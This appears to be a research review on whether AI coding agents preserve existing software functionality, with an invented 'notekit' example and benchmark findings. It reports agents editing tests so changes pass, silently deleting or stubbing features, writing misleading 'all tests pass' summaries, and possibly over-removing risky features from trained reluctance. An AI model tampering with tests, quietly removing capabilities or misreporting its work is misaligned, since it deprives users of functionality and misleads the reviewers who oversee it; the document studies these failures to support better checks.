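# Checking that AI-generated code changes preserve existing functionality

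## What is a behaviour-preservation check, and what counts as lost functionality?

A behaviour-preservation check is any test, comparison or review step that helps show whether software still does what it did before a change. Such checks matter more now that AI systems write many of the changes. An AI system asked to make software safer can satisfy the request by removing or weakening functionality, and the changed software may still pass its tests. No study appears to have directly measured how often AI systems remove or weaken functionality for safety reasons. Indirect evidence from related problems, such as the repair of security flaws, shows how a loss can go unnoticed.

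### Coding agents, diffs and pull requests

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read, edit and run code until it judges a task done. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with older assistants that only help a programmer write individual lines or blocks. An agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, by editing the code, running the compiler or the tests, reading the output and trying again. The paper cites an estimate that in February 2026 between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 active projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, showed traces of agent use.

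A diff records what an agent did to the code by listing, line by line, what a change adds and removes. In the usual notation, set out in GNU's *Detailed Unified*, a plus sign marks an added line, a minus sign marks a removed line and a space marks an unchanged one. An edited line appears twice, with a minus for the old version and a plus for the new one. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines a hunk as a contiguous block of changes. A diff shows all the text that changed, but its length is a poor guide to the consequences, because a hundred altered lines may affect nobody and one altered word in a default setting can affect every program that uses a function.

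Agents usually deliver a diff in a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the shared copy of the code. Other people can discuss the proposal and ask for corrections before anyone merges it. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a page with separate tabs for the description, the automated test results and the diff. An agent that opens a pull request often writes the description too, which is one kind of change summary, the agent's own account of what it changed. A hurried reviewer can read the summary, see that the tests passed and never open the diff tab.

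### What a passing test suite shows

An automated test is a short program that calls part of the software with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For instance, `assert add(2, 3) == 5` passes if `add` returns 5 and fails otherwise. A project's tests form its test suite. A regression test is one that passed before a change and should still pass after it.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra also accepted that a test shows the code is correct for the particular inputs it tries. Similarly, a passing regression test shows that behaviour survived for the inputs in that test, and only in the respects that the test compares. Behaviour can disappear without a test failing if no test runs the affected code,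 or if a test runs it but does not check the result that changed.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes an example from OpenSC, an open-source smart card project. One function converted a name into a number and used that number as a position in a table. Some names produced a number beyond the end of the table, which made the program write to the wrong part of memory and crash. OpenSC's developers fixed the flaw by rejecting numbers that are too large. Sarker and Lahiri compare this fix with a faulty one that reverses a condition, so that the function rejects every name it converts. This prevents the crash because no name reaches the table, but valid names no longer lead to the creation of a file. The faulty version still builds and doesn't crash on the input that exposed the flaw. It also passes the project's own tests, because none of them checks that a valid name still produces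 a file. Sarker and Lahiri made their faulty fixes by altering the developers' fixes, so the case is evidence about test suites, not about how coding agents behave.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent did cause the loss. While the agent was working on Django, a framework for building websites, a collaborator added an interface that controls when Django may combine certain database updates. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, used the new interface at first and then removed it while fixing the problem in its original task. All 39 original tests passed, so none of them can have depended on the new interface. Only a separate preservation check, designed to test whether the collaborator's work was still there, reported the loss. This single case from a qualitative audit doesn't show how often such losses happen, but losses that existing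 tests miss are easy to produce. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 changes to documented behaviour, each of which left the project's existing test suite passing.

How much a test suite can detect depends partly on its coverage, the share of the code that runs when the tests run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Milanese et al., 2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. These figures overstate how well the tests protect existing behaviour, because a test can run a line without checking its result. The paper also describes the measure as a share of *added* lines, so it leaves out deleted lines, which no test can run.

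Which tests passed also matters, because an agent can change the test suite along with the code. In one case from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, an agent deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test confirming that it was gone. The new test passed, but a test file that had passed before the deletion now failed. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. When the researchers restored the original tests, they failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Passing the suite as the agent left it is therefore weaker evidence of preservation than passing the original suite.

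### Capability loss

A capability loss occurs when, after a change, users can no longer do something they could do with the software before, or can do it less well, and nobody authorised the loss. "Capability" here means what the software can do, not what the AI model can do. The definition doesn't depend on test results, because tests can pass while functionality disappears.

Under the last clause of the definition, removing a feature is a declared removal rather than a capability loss if the people in charge of the project approve it and the change names the removal and gives a reason. Users still lose the feature, and whether the reason is good is a separate question. Comparing old and new behaviour cannot establish whether a removal was approved, declared or justified. Sarker and Lahiri found that some of the developers' own security fixes deliberately changed what a program did with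 inputs that had never caused a crash. One fix made OpenSC return an error where it had previously continued. Their method flags such fixes as well as mistakes, so they treat each difference as something for a developer to inspect.

Programmers use the older term "breaking change" for a change to the public interface that can make existing callers fail. The public interface, or API surface, is the set of functions, parameters, defaults, commands, endpoints and settings that others can rely on. (An endpoint is an address at which one program can use another over a network.) Breaking changes and capability losses overlap, but they are not the same. Renaming a function breaks every program that uses the old name, but once those programs adopt the new name, their users can do everything they could before.

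*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies and divides breaking changes into syntactic and behavioural ones. Syntactic changes alter the visible structure of the interface, for example by removing a function. Behavioural changes keep that structure but alter what the code does when it runs. In one study the review cites, behavioural changes made up 1,034 of 1,519 breaking changes (68.1%) in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Behavioural changes produce no error by themselves and are noticed only when another program or a test depends on the old result.

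Capability loss takes at least six forms. The code in this table comes from an invented program for storing documents.

| Form | One-line example | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | `- def export_pdf(doc): return render(doc)` | PDF export no longer exists |
| Stub in place of working code | `def export_pdf(doc): return b""` | Export runs and produces an empty file |
| Narrower accepted input | `if not title.isascii(): raise ValueError("invalid title")` | Titles in Greek or Chinese no longer work |
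| Changed default | `def search(words, include_archive=False):  # was True` | Ordinary searches miss archived documents |
| Silent limit | `results = results[:100]` | The 101st result never appears |
| Swallowed error | `with suppress(OSError): save(doc)` | A full disk no longer produces a warning |

Deletion is the easiest of these to see in a diff, because each removed line is marked with a minus sign. It is also common in ordinary software development. Chen and colleagues report that, in one study, 1,211 of 3,075 web interfaces had dropped an address without first marking it as due for removal. In an undated complaint on a Google forum, *Google AI Studio’s Build mode seems to be behaving incorrectly*, a user describes asking an AI tool to tidy a file of about 1,600 lines without changing its behaviour. The user says the tool returned 400 to 500 lines, dropped existing features without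 warning and reported the task as completed. This is an anecdote and doesn't establish the cause.

A stub is harder to notice than a deletion because the function's name remains, so a check that looks only for the name will pass. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a similar problem in new code. Agents that had access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library they had been asked for unused or missing.

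Changing a default setting affects people who never specified that setting in their own code. Scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, once changed the default for a setting called `gamma`. In an example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the change raised a model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82. A changed default is therefore not always a loss, but this one still changed the output of programs that nobody had edited.

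A line or two of code can narrow the accepted input, impose a silent limit or swallow an error. Such code often looks like good practice, because careful programmers do validate input, cap the size of requests and handle errors. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that changes to input validation and error handling were among the clearest differences between code by agents and code by people. They did not count capability losses, but such losses can occur in these parts of a program.

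### An invented example: notekit

Notekit is an invented Python library for working with notes. Suppose that its owner gives a coding agent this request: "Make notekit safe to expose to the public." Four of the library's functions matter here:

- `run_macro(text)` carries out small commands that users write inside their notes.
- `load(path, format)` reads a note from a file. The format is either JSON, a plain-text format, or pickle, Python's own format for storing objects.
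- `fetch(url, follow_redirects=True)` copies a web page into a note. By default it follows redirects, by which a web server sends a visitor on to a different address.
- `share(note, recipients)` sends a note to a list of people and returns one receipt for each.

The original test suite covers only `share` and the JSON option of `load`. One test shares a note with 25 people and checks for 25 receipts. The agent's diff, abbreviated here, makes five changes, with the letters A to E in place of line numbers.

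```diff
--- notekit.py
+++ notekit.py
@@ A @@
-def run_macro(text):
-    return execute(parse(text))
@@ B @@
 def load(path, format):
-    if format == "pickle":
-        return load_pickle(path)
     if format == "json":
         return load_json(path)
     raise ValueError("unknown format")
@@ C @@
-def fetch(url, follow_redirects=True):
+def fetch(url, follow_redirects=False):
@@ D @@
 def share(note, recipients):
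-    return [send(note, r) for r in recipients]
+    return [send(note, r) for r in recipients[:10]]
--- test_notekit.py
+++ test_notekit.py
@@ E @@
-    assert len(share(note, twenty_five_people)) == 25
+    assert len(share(note, twenty_five_people)) == 10
```

Change A deletes the public function `run_macro`. Change B drops the pickle option from `load` because a malicious pickle file can run arbitrary code when a program loads it. Python's documentation warns that the pickle module "is not secure". Change C makes `fetch` stop following redirects unless the caller asks for them. Change D makes `share` send a note to only the first 10 recipients, with no error for the rest. Change E edits the test with 25 people so that it expects 10 receipts. Test tampering means altering a test to make it pass without authority to change what the test requires. Whether Change E is test tampering depends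 on who may decide how many people a note can reach.

The agent's change summary reads "Hardened input handling. All tests pass." The tests do pass, but no test calls `run_macro` or `fetch`, none loads a pickle file, and the sharing test now checks for the number of receipts that the new code returns.

Researchers have begun to grade agents on preservation as well as on the task itself. *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of 188 requests to improve qualities other than function, includes "functional preservation checks", and the best agent passed them 70.0% of the time. For a change like the one to notekit, a project can rerun its regression tests. It can also write characterisation tests, which record what the code does now, whether right or wrong, and run them on the new version. A tool can compare the public interface before and after the change. Even where it has no tests, the project can compare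 the new version against a feature inventory, which is a reviewed list of what the software must be able to do, with evidence for each entry. Someone can also compare the agent's summary with the diff, a second model can search the diff for losses, and a human reviewer can examine the change before approving it.

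## Why does a request for safer code end in lost functionality?

A safety requirement often has the form "the program must not do X", so one way to meet it is to delete any feature that could do X. Whether that is also the easiest way depends on what other checks the change has to pass.

When tests cover the safety goal but not the old behaviour, removing the feature is the easiest way to pass them. For example, the pickle option in notekit's `load` function lets a malicious file run code. Suppose the agent writes a test that tries to load such a file and passes if the file's code doesn't run. The agent could pass this test by writing a restricted loader that accepts only the kinds of object a note contains, but it would have to work out which objects real notes contain. It could also delete the two lines that handle pickle files, which is a shorter change and less likely to go wrong. Either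 change would also pass notekit's original suite, which never loads a pickle file.

Researchers who measure the security of generated code have to account for lost functionality. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a solution can always be secure if it implements no meaningful feature, so it counts a solution as secure only if it also works. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) points out that code that rejects every input passes security tests.

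The argument also depends on the agent having a reason to settle for the easiest change that passes the tests. Some search programs are designed to stop at the first edit that passes every test. A language model won't necessarily stop there, but a limit on the number of steps, or training that rewards passing tests, could push it to do so.

### Two other explanations

An agent might instead remove a feature because it misreads the request. "Make notekit safe to expose to the public" leaves unclear whether the public should be able to run macros. An agent could take this as permission to remove anything risky, and might then delete `run_macro` even if a test covered it.

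An agent might also weaken an existing feature because it resembles something the model would refuse to write. Companies train language models to decline some harmful requests, and that training might carry over to maintenance work.

Researchers could separate these causes with an experiment. They would start with programs whose risky features work but have no tests, ask an agent to make each program safer, and count the features that disappear. They would then repeat the request with tests of the old behaviour in place. A sharp fall in removals would suggest that the missing tests mattered. But an agent that can read the tests can also infer that somebody wants the features, so a third version should leave out the new tests and add one sentence to the request, such as "Keep every file format that `load` accepts." If that sentence prevents as many removals as the tests do, misreading the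 request is enough to explain the removals.

An agent's reluctance should depend on what the feature is for. Researchers could compare two functions with the same technical risk and test coverage, one that emails appointment reminders and one that emails unsolicited advertising. If agents remove the advertising function more often, the purpose of the code is affecting the result. The difference should also appear when the user asks for something unrelated to safety, such as faster code. The agent's explanation would be weak evidence, because a summary such as "Hardened input handling" fits all of these causes.

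No study appears to have run this experiment, or even to have counted the removed features, which is its first step. There also appear to be no well-documented cases of an agent removing a feature on ethical grounds, or quietly doing only part of a task for that reason. The existing evidence comes from related problems, and most of it concerns the role of tests.

### Repair systems that deleted code

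Before language models could edit whole projects, researchers built programs that repaired bugs by trial and error. Such a program starts with a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It edits the code, runs the suite and accepts the edit if every test passes. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the output of three of these programs, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects.

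Qi and colleagues first ran the repaired programs again and compared their output with the correct output. Most of the patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed. They then read each patch that passed to see whether it amounted to a single deletion. They counted an inserted `return` or `exit` statement as a deletion, since it stops the code after it from running.

| System | Patches examined | Patches that really passed the tests | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion | Defects with a correct repair |
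|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

Across the three systems, 163 of the 181 passing patches (90%) did nothing more than delete functionality.

Weak tests allowed this in two ways. The first was that some tests never checked the program's output. For libtiff, a library for handling images, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes, with zero meaning that it reports no error. A program that did the wrong thing and returned zero would pass. This is why so many patches in the table failed once Qi and colleagues compared the output.

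The deletions that remained after the comparison had a different cause. Often the test that triggered the bug was the only one that used the affected feature. Deleting the code it exercised therefore stopped the failure without causing any other test to fail. Some of the resulting programs could no longer do standard jobs such as decompressing files.

The same process also deleted security checks. In one version of libtiff, a check against oversized numbers sometimes rejected valid input. A test exposed this mistake, but no test required the check to reject anything. The repair systems removed the check, which restored an old flaw that let a remote attacker run code. The behavior at risk is the one without a test, which was a security check in libtiff and might be a feature in notekit if its tests cover only security.

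Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to test how much of the other systems' success could be explained by deletion. Kali deletes a statement or block, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a `return`. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, 10 for RSRepair and 27 for AE. It found correct patches for three, the same number as AE and more than the other two. Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's deletions to show developers where a bug is, but don't recommend using them as fixes.

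Qi and colleagues also corrected the faulty scripts and added tests to expose each bad patch. GenProg then produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it produced none. The stronger tests blocked the harmful deletions but did not help GenProg find a correct repair. A modern coding agent can write a much wider range of changes, so a stronger suite might lead it to a proper fix instead of no fix.

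GenProg follows no written request and has no training about harmful content, so neither misreading nor reluctance can explain its deletions. One-sided tests and a search for any change that passed were enough to cause them. This doesn't show whether the same causes affect a language model as strongly, since it can often infer that users want to keep a feature.

### Security instructions and working code

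Some evidence on language models comes from SusVibes, a December 2025 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. It tests "vibe coding", which means describing what software should do and accepting the generated code with little review. Its 186 tasks come from open-source Python projects. In each case, a developer had written a feature with a security flaw that the project later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. The project's functional tests checked whether the new version worked, and tests associated with the security fix checked whether the agent had repeated the mistake.

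In the main tests, the agents did poorly on security. SWE-agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, more than any other agent, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Its instructions already included a general reminder to consider security, so Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger kinds of guidance with the same agent and model.

Zhao and colleagues had the agent choose the risks it thought relevant from a list of known types of software weakness, then write the feature with those risks in mind. The share of tasks with working code fell by 7.0 percentage points, to 50.0%, while the share with working and secure code rose to 14.5%. That amounts to about 13 fewer tasks with working code and about five more with code that was both working and secure. When the researchers instead named the actual risk in the task, the share with working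 code fell only to 55.4%, and the share with working and secure code rose to 15.1%.

The difference between the two conditions may arise because the agent guarded against too many types of weakness. It chose an average of 7.2 types per task, although a task had only 1.1 relevant types, so most of its choices were irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may concentrate on security and leave out functional requirements or unusual cases. A request like the one for notekit resembles the condition with the larger loss, because it leaves the agent to decide what the dangers are.

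The SusVibes comparison is indirect evidence about capability loss because the agents were writing missing features. A failure is therefore a feature that never worked, rather than one that users lost. The comparison also covers only one agent with one model from 2025.

Guo and colleagues found that security guidance need not reduce functionality so much. When they gave three agents a one-line security reminder, the share of tasks with working code changed by at most 1.8 points in either direction. Their own system, PRECEPT, builds a library of written security principles from an agent's past failures, and the agent reads the relevant ones before it writes code. A revised principle describes when it applies, what the code must check and what behaviour must remain allowed. PRECEPT tests each revision by running the agent, and rejects the revision if the share of tasks with working code falls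 clearly more than three points below the agent's share with no library.

The statement of what must remain allowed addresses a problem from an early trial, in which a library written by a model scored worse than no guidance because it led the agent to reject valid input. With the finished libraries, the three agents wrote working code for 48.9% to 51.4% of 129 unseen Python tasks, compared with 45.0% to 51.3% without guidance, and none did worse. The proportion of working code that was also secure rose from about 80% to at least 97%.

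It is unclear which part of PRECEPT keeps the code working. In a shorter run, Guo and colleagues switched off the rule for accepting revisions, and the agent wrote working code for 48.1% of the tasks, slightly more than the 47.4% with the rule on. When they applied the libraries to CWEval, a benchmark in five languages, the share of working code fell by more than three percentage points, and the library learned from Python tasks did the most damage in C, C++ and JavaScript. On tasks from SusVibes, where agents work in large existing projects, the libraries caused no loss of functionality but did not significantly improve security. So PRECEPT avoids the loss of functionality on short Python functions like those it learned from, but it has not yet been shown to make code in large projects safer.

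A sensible security rule can break a feature when an agent applies it to the wrong task. For example, PRECEPT had learned a principle for preventing leaks of sensitive information, which was that the agent should fill in templates with Python's `str.format`. Some other tasks used templates with double braces, which `str.format` handles differently, so the agent's code turned `Hello, {{name}}!` into `Hello, {Alice}!`. The code was secure whenever it worked, but attempts that had consulted this principle failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest.

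### A check in the wrong place

Agents can also break existing features by putting a reasonable check in the wrong place. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Apache Dubbo, a framework for programs that call one another over a network. Dubbo has a chain of components that handle the parameters of a call. The task was to stop the last component from decoding stream parameters, because the framework supplies the stream itself. In the developers' version, the component still accepts the stream but skips the decoding. The agent used the same condition but put it in the function that decides whether to accept a parameter. The component then rejected every stream, and three previously passing tests failed.

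This was an ordinary programming task, not a request for safer code, so we can't infer from it how often such requests lead to lost functionality. But it shows how small the difference can be between handling a special case and refusing it. In notekit, a check for dangerous macros could block the dangerous commands or reject every note that contains a macro, and the two versions might differ only in where the agent puts one line.

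Existing tests caught the loss in Dubbo, but Deng and colleagues also found a deletion that tests missed. In Nushell, a command-line shell, an agent had to make the compiler report an error when a program uses `break` outside a loop. The agent deleted the function that checks whether code is inside a loop and suppressed the error far more widely than necessary. The tests passed anyway because a fallback elsewhere in the compiler happened to catch the mistake. The project's requirements called for the deleted function, and later work could have depended on it.

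### Evidence against a general trade-off

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) found no sign that patches that close a security flaw break more of the program than patches that leave it open. The study asked a model from Google's Gemini Flash series for five patches for each of 64 known security flaws in Java programs, which gave 319 usable results. One test carried out the attack, and the project's test suite checked that the program still worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for functionality and 0.251 for security. The correlation between the two scores was 0.267, which Al-Maamari reports as not significant and takes as evidence that there is no trade-off between security and functionality.

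The significance figure looks wrong, because a correlation of that size would be significant at the usual 5% level with either 319 patches or 64 flaws. Correcting it would not support a trade-off between security and functionality, though, because the more secure patches tended to preserve more functionality. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a patch that doesn't compile fails both kinds of test.

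Of the 80 patches that blocked the attack, 79 also passed the functionality tests. Al-Maamari classed only four of the 319 patches as removing too much functionality, and those four also appear to have failed to block the attack. At least in this experiment, the model's failures usually came from misunderstanding the flaw, and it rarely removed functionality wholesale.

But the experiment left out many of the conditions that encourage a model to remove functionality. The prompt included the instruction "Preserve all original functionality", which an ordinary request for safer software may not include. The model also wrote each patch in one attempt without running tests, so it couldn't keep trying changes until one passed. And a high functionality score can hide a lost feature. The score is the share of tests that pass, so a patch that breaks a feature covered by one test in a thousand can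 still score 0.999. That was the median score, yet 164 patches failed on both security and functionality.

The type of flaw made a difference too. For infinite loops, the patches fixed 45% of cases and scored 0.999 for functionality. For flaws in handling XML external entities, which let a document pull in content from other files or addresses, they fixed 40% and scored 0.631. Al-Maamari suggests that these patches often switch off the entity feature, which affects both scores, although a lower share of them compiled. No user wants an infinite loop, but some may rely on external entities. A trade-off is more likely when people use the dangerous behaviour itself, as with notekit's macros and pickle files.

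### Why repair benchmarks test security and functionality together

A benchmark for security repairs needs a way to distinguish patches that fix vulnerable code from patches that remove its functionality. The simplest design runs only an exploit test, which carries out the attack and passes if the attack fails. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Khan et al., 2025) used this design to compare 14 models. The prompt asked the models not to change anything else in the code, but a patch counted as successful if it compiled and passed the exploit tests. A patch that disabled the vulnerable function could therefore count as a success, unless the exploit test also checked for a useful result.

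Measuring security only among working programs helps, but it can still mislead. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 work and 30 of those are secure, so half of its working code is secure. If stricter instructions then break 20 of the insecure programs, that share rises to 75% (30 of 40), even though the number of working, secure programs hasn't changed. Guo and colleagues therefore report the share of all attempts that pass both kinds of test, alongside the share that work. In this example, the joint share stays at 30%, and the share that work falls from 60% to 40%.

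In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) apply the joint standard to 116 flaws in software built around language models. They prepared 429 security tests and 411 functionality tests, with several versions of each attack so that a patch can't succeed by blocking only one version. Across 20 combinations of agent and model, an average of 72.3% of patches passed only one kind of test, so a benchmark with only one kind would have accepted many failed repairs. The figure doesn't show how often agents removed too much functionality, because it combines patches that blocked the attack but broke the program with patches that kept the program working but left it open to attack.

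Not all benchmarks apply the joint standard yet. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, four of seven benchmarks for repairing conventional security flaws had no functionality tests. Adding such tests helps only if they cover the functionality that a fix breaks. The faulty OpenSC fix that rejects every name it converts would meet both requirements, because it stops the crash and the project's own tests still pass.

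## How often do coding agents break working behaviour, and do they delete too much or too little?

Coding agents regularly break existing features during ordinary programming work. When a change calls for deletion, they more often leave old code in place than remove too much, although some models do the reverse. The evidence comes from benchmarks on adding features, fixing bugs and removing obsolete code. None of them isolates the effect of asking for safer software, so they can't show whether such requests make either mistake more common.

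### How often agents break existing tests

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on Scorch, an open-source Python library for calculations on large tables of numbers. The agent had to add a feature in 194 tasks and reorganise code without changing its behaviour in the other five. Scorch's own tests mostly run an operation on random numbers and compare the result with PyTorch's, an established library. The table shows how often an agent's patch made at least one existing test fail, and the share of tasks in which every test passed, including any the agent added.

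| Model | Patches that broke an existing test | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.6% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.2% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 passed slightly more tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.3-Codex, but also broke existing tests more often. The tests that agents wrote themselves sometimes missed such breakages. In 19 of GPT-5.5's runs, every test the agent had added passed while an older test failed.

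Two features of the experiment probably raised these rates. Each task included an instruction not to run the test suite, although nothing prevented the agent from running it. In everyday use, an agent would normally run the tests and could fix some failures before submitting. Many tasks also required edits to the part of Scorch that generates code for all its operations, where one small mistake can break many features.

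*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave agents a longer job and let them run code and tests. It used 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent began each request in a new conversation, with the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

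Depending on the model, agents broke at least one previously passing test in 22.9% to 42.8% of attempts. Each attempt contains 20 requests, so the risk per request is much lower, between about 1.3% and 2.8% if it is equal and independent across requests. The share of attempts with a broken test fell across successive Claude models, from 42.4% for Opus 4.8 to 28.1% for Opus 5 and 22.9% for Opus 5.5.

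The broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. The agent couldn't see the official tests for those requests and didn't remember writing the code, which may be why it broke those tests. Cuadron and Gupta also had a language model label the cause of each failed request, and they describe the labels as indicative because no human checked them. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request.

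Asking an agent to repair its work can lead it to break more working behaviour. In one version of the experiment, the agent was told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and it had one chance to fix the problem. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, but the share in which a passing test broke along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

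Failures also carry over into later work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the code the agent had produced in earlier tasks. Two-thirds of the agent-made starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks. These failures include features the agent never got working, so the figure is not a regression rate. Only 1.9% of the tasks that started from this failing code ended with all the accumulated tests passing, so failures tend to persist unless someone corrects them. When the agent's earlier code passed every test and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did about as well starting from that code as from the developers' code.

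All these figures leave out lost functionality that no test detects. They also count failures that may never reach users, because a project that runs the same test can reject the change.

### Agents often keep code that developers delete

If agents break so much, one might expect them to delete too freely. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, found a tendency in the other direction, which they call deletion avoidance. They compared agents' patches with developers' patches for the same problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Their main measure is deletion recall, the share of the developers' deletions that the agent also makes:

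R = |G ∩ M| / |G|

G is the set of lines the developers deleted, M is the set the agent deleted, and G ∩ M is the set both deleted. Vertical bars denote the number of lines in a set. An edited line counts as a deletion, but a line that only moves within the same function does not.

Suppose notekit's developers drop the pickle format by deleting five lines, two in `load` and three in a helper function. An agent given the same task deletes the two lines in `load` but leaves the helper. Its recall is 2/5, or 40%. In a second task, the developers delete one line and the agent deletes the same line, for a recall of 100%. Ebrahimi and colleagues average recall over tasks, which gives 70% here, even though the agent made only three of the six deletions.

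They applied this measure to five models that used the same agent software, on the 197 tasks that all five had solved. Average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, so patches that passed the tests omitted an average of 28.3% to 34.8% of the developers' deletions per task. In at least half of these tasks, each model made all of the developers' deletions, but in about a quarter it made fewer than 40% of them.

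The agents usually found the right part of the program. With every deleted line weighted equally, they edited the right file for at least 92.5% of the lines and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%, but they removed the exact line only 44.6% to 51.6% of the time.

In many cases, the agent added a condition that made the program bypass the old code, a pattern Ebrahimi and colleagues call "Guard-and-Go". They used a language model to classify the patches, and it found this pattern in 494 of 1,703 passing patches (29.0%). In the most common form, the new condition handles the input that caused the bug, and the old code still handles everything else.

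A developer's patch is only one possible solution, so keeping a line that the developers deleted isn't necessarily a mistake. Keeping the old code may even be the more cautious choice for someone worried about lost functionality, but later readers then have to work out whether the program still needs both the old code and the new. Guard-and-Go patches also passed the tests less often than patches that deleted or replaced the old code (72.2% against 85.2%), although this may be because agents added guards more often on harder tasks.

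Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested how much the benchmark's scores depended on tests that never check whether old code was removed. They chose 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' changes, and added a test to each that fails if a particular piece of old code remains. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, each attempted every task once. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, and 57 (41.9%) passed the new test as well. The drop would probably be smaller across the whole benchmark, because the researchers picked tasks with many deletions and excluded code that an existing test already covered. The new tests check the source code without running it, so they would reject a patch that kept the old code but behaved correctly.

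### Finding where a removal should stop

In a normal bug fix, an agent might keep old code because it doesn't realise that the code should go. To rule this out, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which the only correct change is a deletion. They took difficult tasks from real commits (saved changes). The median file had 1,551 lines, of which the model had to delete about 34 in four separate places. The model received the whole file and a request that was typically about eight words long. It succeeded if it removed everything the request covered, rather than commenting it out, and left the rest of the code working as before.

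Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 12 models, at 79.0%, and the weakest scored 18.0%. Most failures (69.8%) left in place some of the code that should have been removed. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, though, the more common failure was to remove all of that code but also delete or change something else. GPT-5.6 Sol left code behind in fewer tasks than the much older GPT-4.1 (20 compared with 114), but it made an invalid change after a complete removal in more of them (32 compared with 14).

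Five of the models also attempted the tasks with more help. An explicit instruction to delete the code and not work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Pointing to the right region of the file added between 0 and 7 points. Only a list of the exact lines helped every model, by 6.5 to 31.5 points. The models evidently understood that they should delete code but had trouble working out which lines to delete.

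Giving models the exact lines to remove did not solve the problem for most of them. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 97.7% of tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5%. In 3.0% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol left in code it was supposed to remove. In the other 16.5%, it removed all the listed lines but also deleted other code or made some other invalid change. Across the five models, this second kind of failure occurred in 1.7% to 26.0% of attempts.

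Training a model to delete more can also shift its errors from leaving unwanted code behind to damaging other code. Ebrahimi and colleagues added deletion examples to a small model's training data, at about 0.7% of the total. The share of CanItDelete tasks in which the model left behind code it should have deleted fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. About half of that drop came from correct edits, and the other half from edits that deleted everything they should have but damaged something else. The trial covered one model, which still succeeded on only 13.7% of the tasks.

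### Both errors in one benchmark

Unlike CanItDelete, where the code to delete has already been chosen, *RepoClean* leaves that decision to the agent. Its 200 tasks come from 34 Python projects whose developers had deleted obsolete code. The researchers put the old code back into a recent version of each project, which made at least one test file fail. The agent had to find and remove the obsolete code without damaging anything the current version needed, which meant deleting an average of 257 lines across about 16 files.

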